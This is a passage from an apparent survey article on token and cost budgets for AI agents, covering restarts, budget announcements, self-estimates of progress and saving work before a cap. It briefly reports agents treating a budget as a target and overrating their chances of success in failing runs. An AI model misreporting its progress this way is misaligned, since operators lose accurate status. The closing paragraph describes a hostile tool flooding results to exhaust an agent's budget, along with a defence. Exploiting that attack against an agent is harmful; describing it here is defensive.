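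For coding agents, task difficulty seems to matter more. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and agent program and found that attempts at the same task usually had the same outcome. After 20,000 tokens, their predictors were no better than chance at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task.

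They then used the recordings to calculate what would have happened if a host had restarted the least promising half of active runs at that point, with a total cap of 75,000 tokens:

| Agent program and model | Success when continuing | Success with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% |

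A restart threw away everything the agent had learned about the code and left only 55,000 tokens for the new attempt. Continuing also did better and cost less than restarting in 216 of the 224 combinations of settings Srinivasan and colleagues tried.

Restarts look better when the new run can use the old run's work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* tested restarts with a failure predictor set to allow false alarms on about a quarter of successful runs. Restarting from scratch raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%, while offering the new run the old run's code edits raised it to 71.8%. The new run didn't receive the old conversation, so it could reuse the edits without being exposed to the faulty reasoning.

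Another option is to return to an earlier point in the same run. *AgentRewind* (2026) reports that once an agent is stuck, continuing stops helping sooner than the alternatives do, because further repairs start from an already damaged state.

### Telling the agent its budget

An agent that knows its budget might plan better and stop in time. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes BATS, a web research system that shows the agent how many tool calls it has left. After each proposed answer, a checking step accepts it, continues or changes strategy, depending partly on the remaining budget. Accuracy was 18.7% when the agent stopped early and 24.6% when it used the rest of its budget for these guided retries. The benefit therefore came from using the remaining tool calls to try a different approach as well as from knowing how many were left.

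Simply telling agents their token cap may not help them complete more tasks. Nabi and colleagues told some agents their cap and gave others an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Under the same cap, agents with no extra sentence repaired 53.5% of programs, those told the cap repaired 57.9%, and those given the irrelevant sentence repaired 60.7%. Without the irrelevant sentence as a comparison, announcing the cap would have looked useful. A countdown after every turn also did no better than an irrelevant message in the same place. These budgets allowed only one or two attempts, which left little to plan, so agents on longer tasks may benefit more.

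Agents can also treat a stated budget as a target. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, agents limited to eight actions typically answered on the eighth, even when their source kept failing. When the limit was 16, they answered on the sixteenth, making about twice as many calls to the failing source with no more success.

Models also overrun tight budgets, as they did with TALE. One reason is that they estimate poorly how much work remains. In all 20 combinations of model and task type in *BAGEN*, models underestimated their remaining budget use more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, models still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They usually identified the failure only in the last fifth of the run.

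Training raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether a task was still possible from 25.5% to about 90%. But even after further training, its estimated range for the remaining resource use contained the true figure at most 47% of the time. Ye and Tan describe another approach, BudgetThinker, which inserts budget reminders as the model writes and trains it to follow them.

None of this replaces a hard cap. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), researchers told agents they had a budget of five million tokens, and many agents used it all before submitting their work. When the researchers kept the stated budget but stopped enforcing it, some agents produced much better results. Most of the remaining weaknesses were unrelated to the budget.

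### Saving work before the stop

A cap does less harm if the agent can hand over its partial work. The host can warn the agent while there is still enough money to write a summary, save files and list unfinished steps. In the earlier example with a $10 cap, the run has cost $9.06 in uncached input after 53 calls, and two more calls bring it to $9.74. After call 54, only one more call fits. To allow two closing calls, the host therefore has to warn the agent at about 90% of the budget.

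The right moment for the warning depends on the size of the context, so a fixed percentage won't suit every run. With a $1 cap, the same agent has spent 83 cents after 14 calls, and its next two calls, at 10 and 11 cents, would take it over the cap. The warning would have to come one call earlier, at 73 cents.

*Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) uses a forced ending. If the agent has no answer when it runs out of tool calls or its remaining tokens fall below a set share of the budget, the host picks the most promising line of work and makes the model answer from the evidence gathered so far. This suits a research question, where a partial answer may be useful. It is riskier for a task such as moving money between accounts, where the agent should report that it hasn't finished.

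The host can also save some work without another model call. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, automatically submits its existing edits when a run exceeds its budget. By contrast, when a reply took the agent that Nabi and colleagues tested over the cap, the host ended the run without testing the repair in that reply, even though the test would have used no tokens.

A hostile tool could try to prevent an orderly ending by returning a huge result just after the warning. An extra 200,000 tokens would add 60 cents to each closing call, enough to exhaust the money set aside in the $10 example. After the warning, the host can refuse outside tool calls and allow the agent only to write its summary. The host should copy the agent's files first, so they survive if the closing calls fail.
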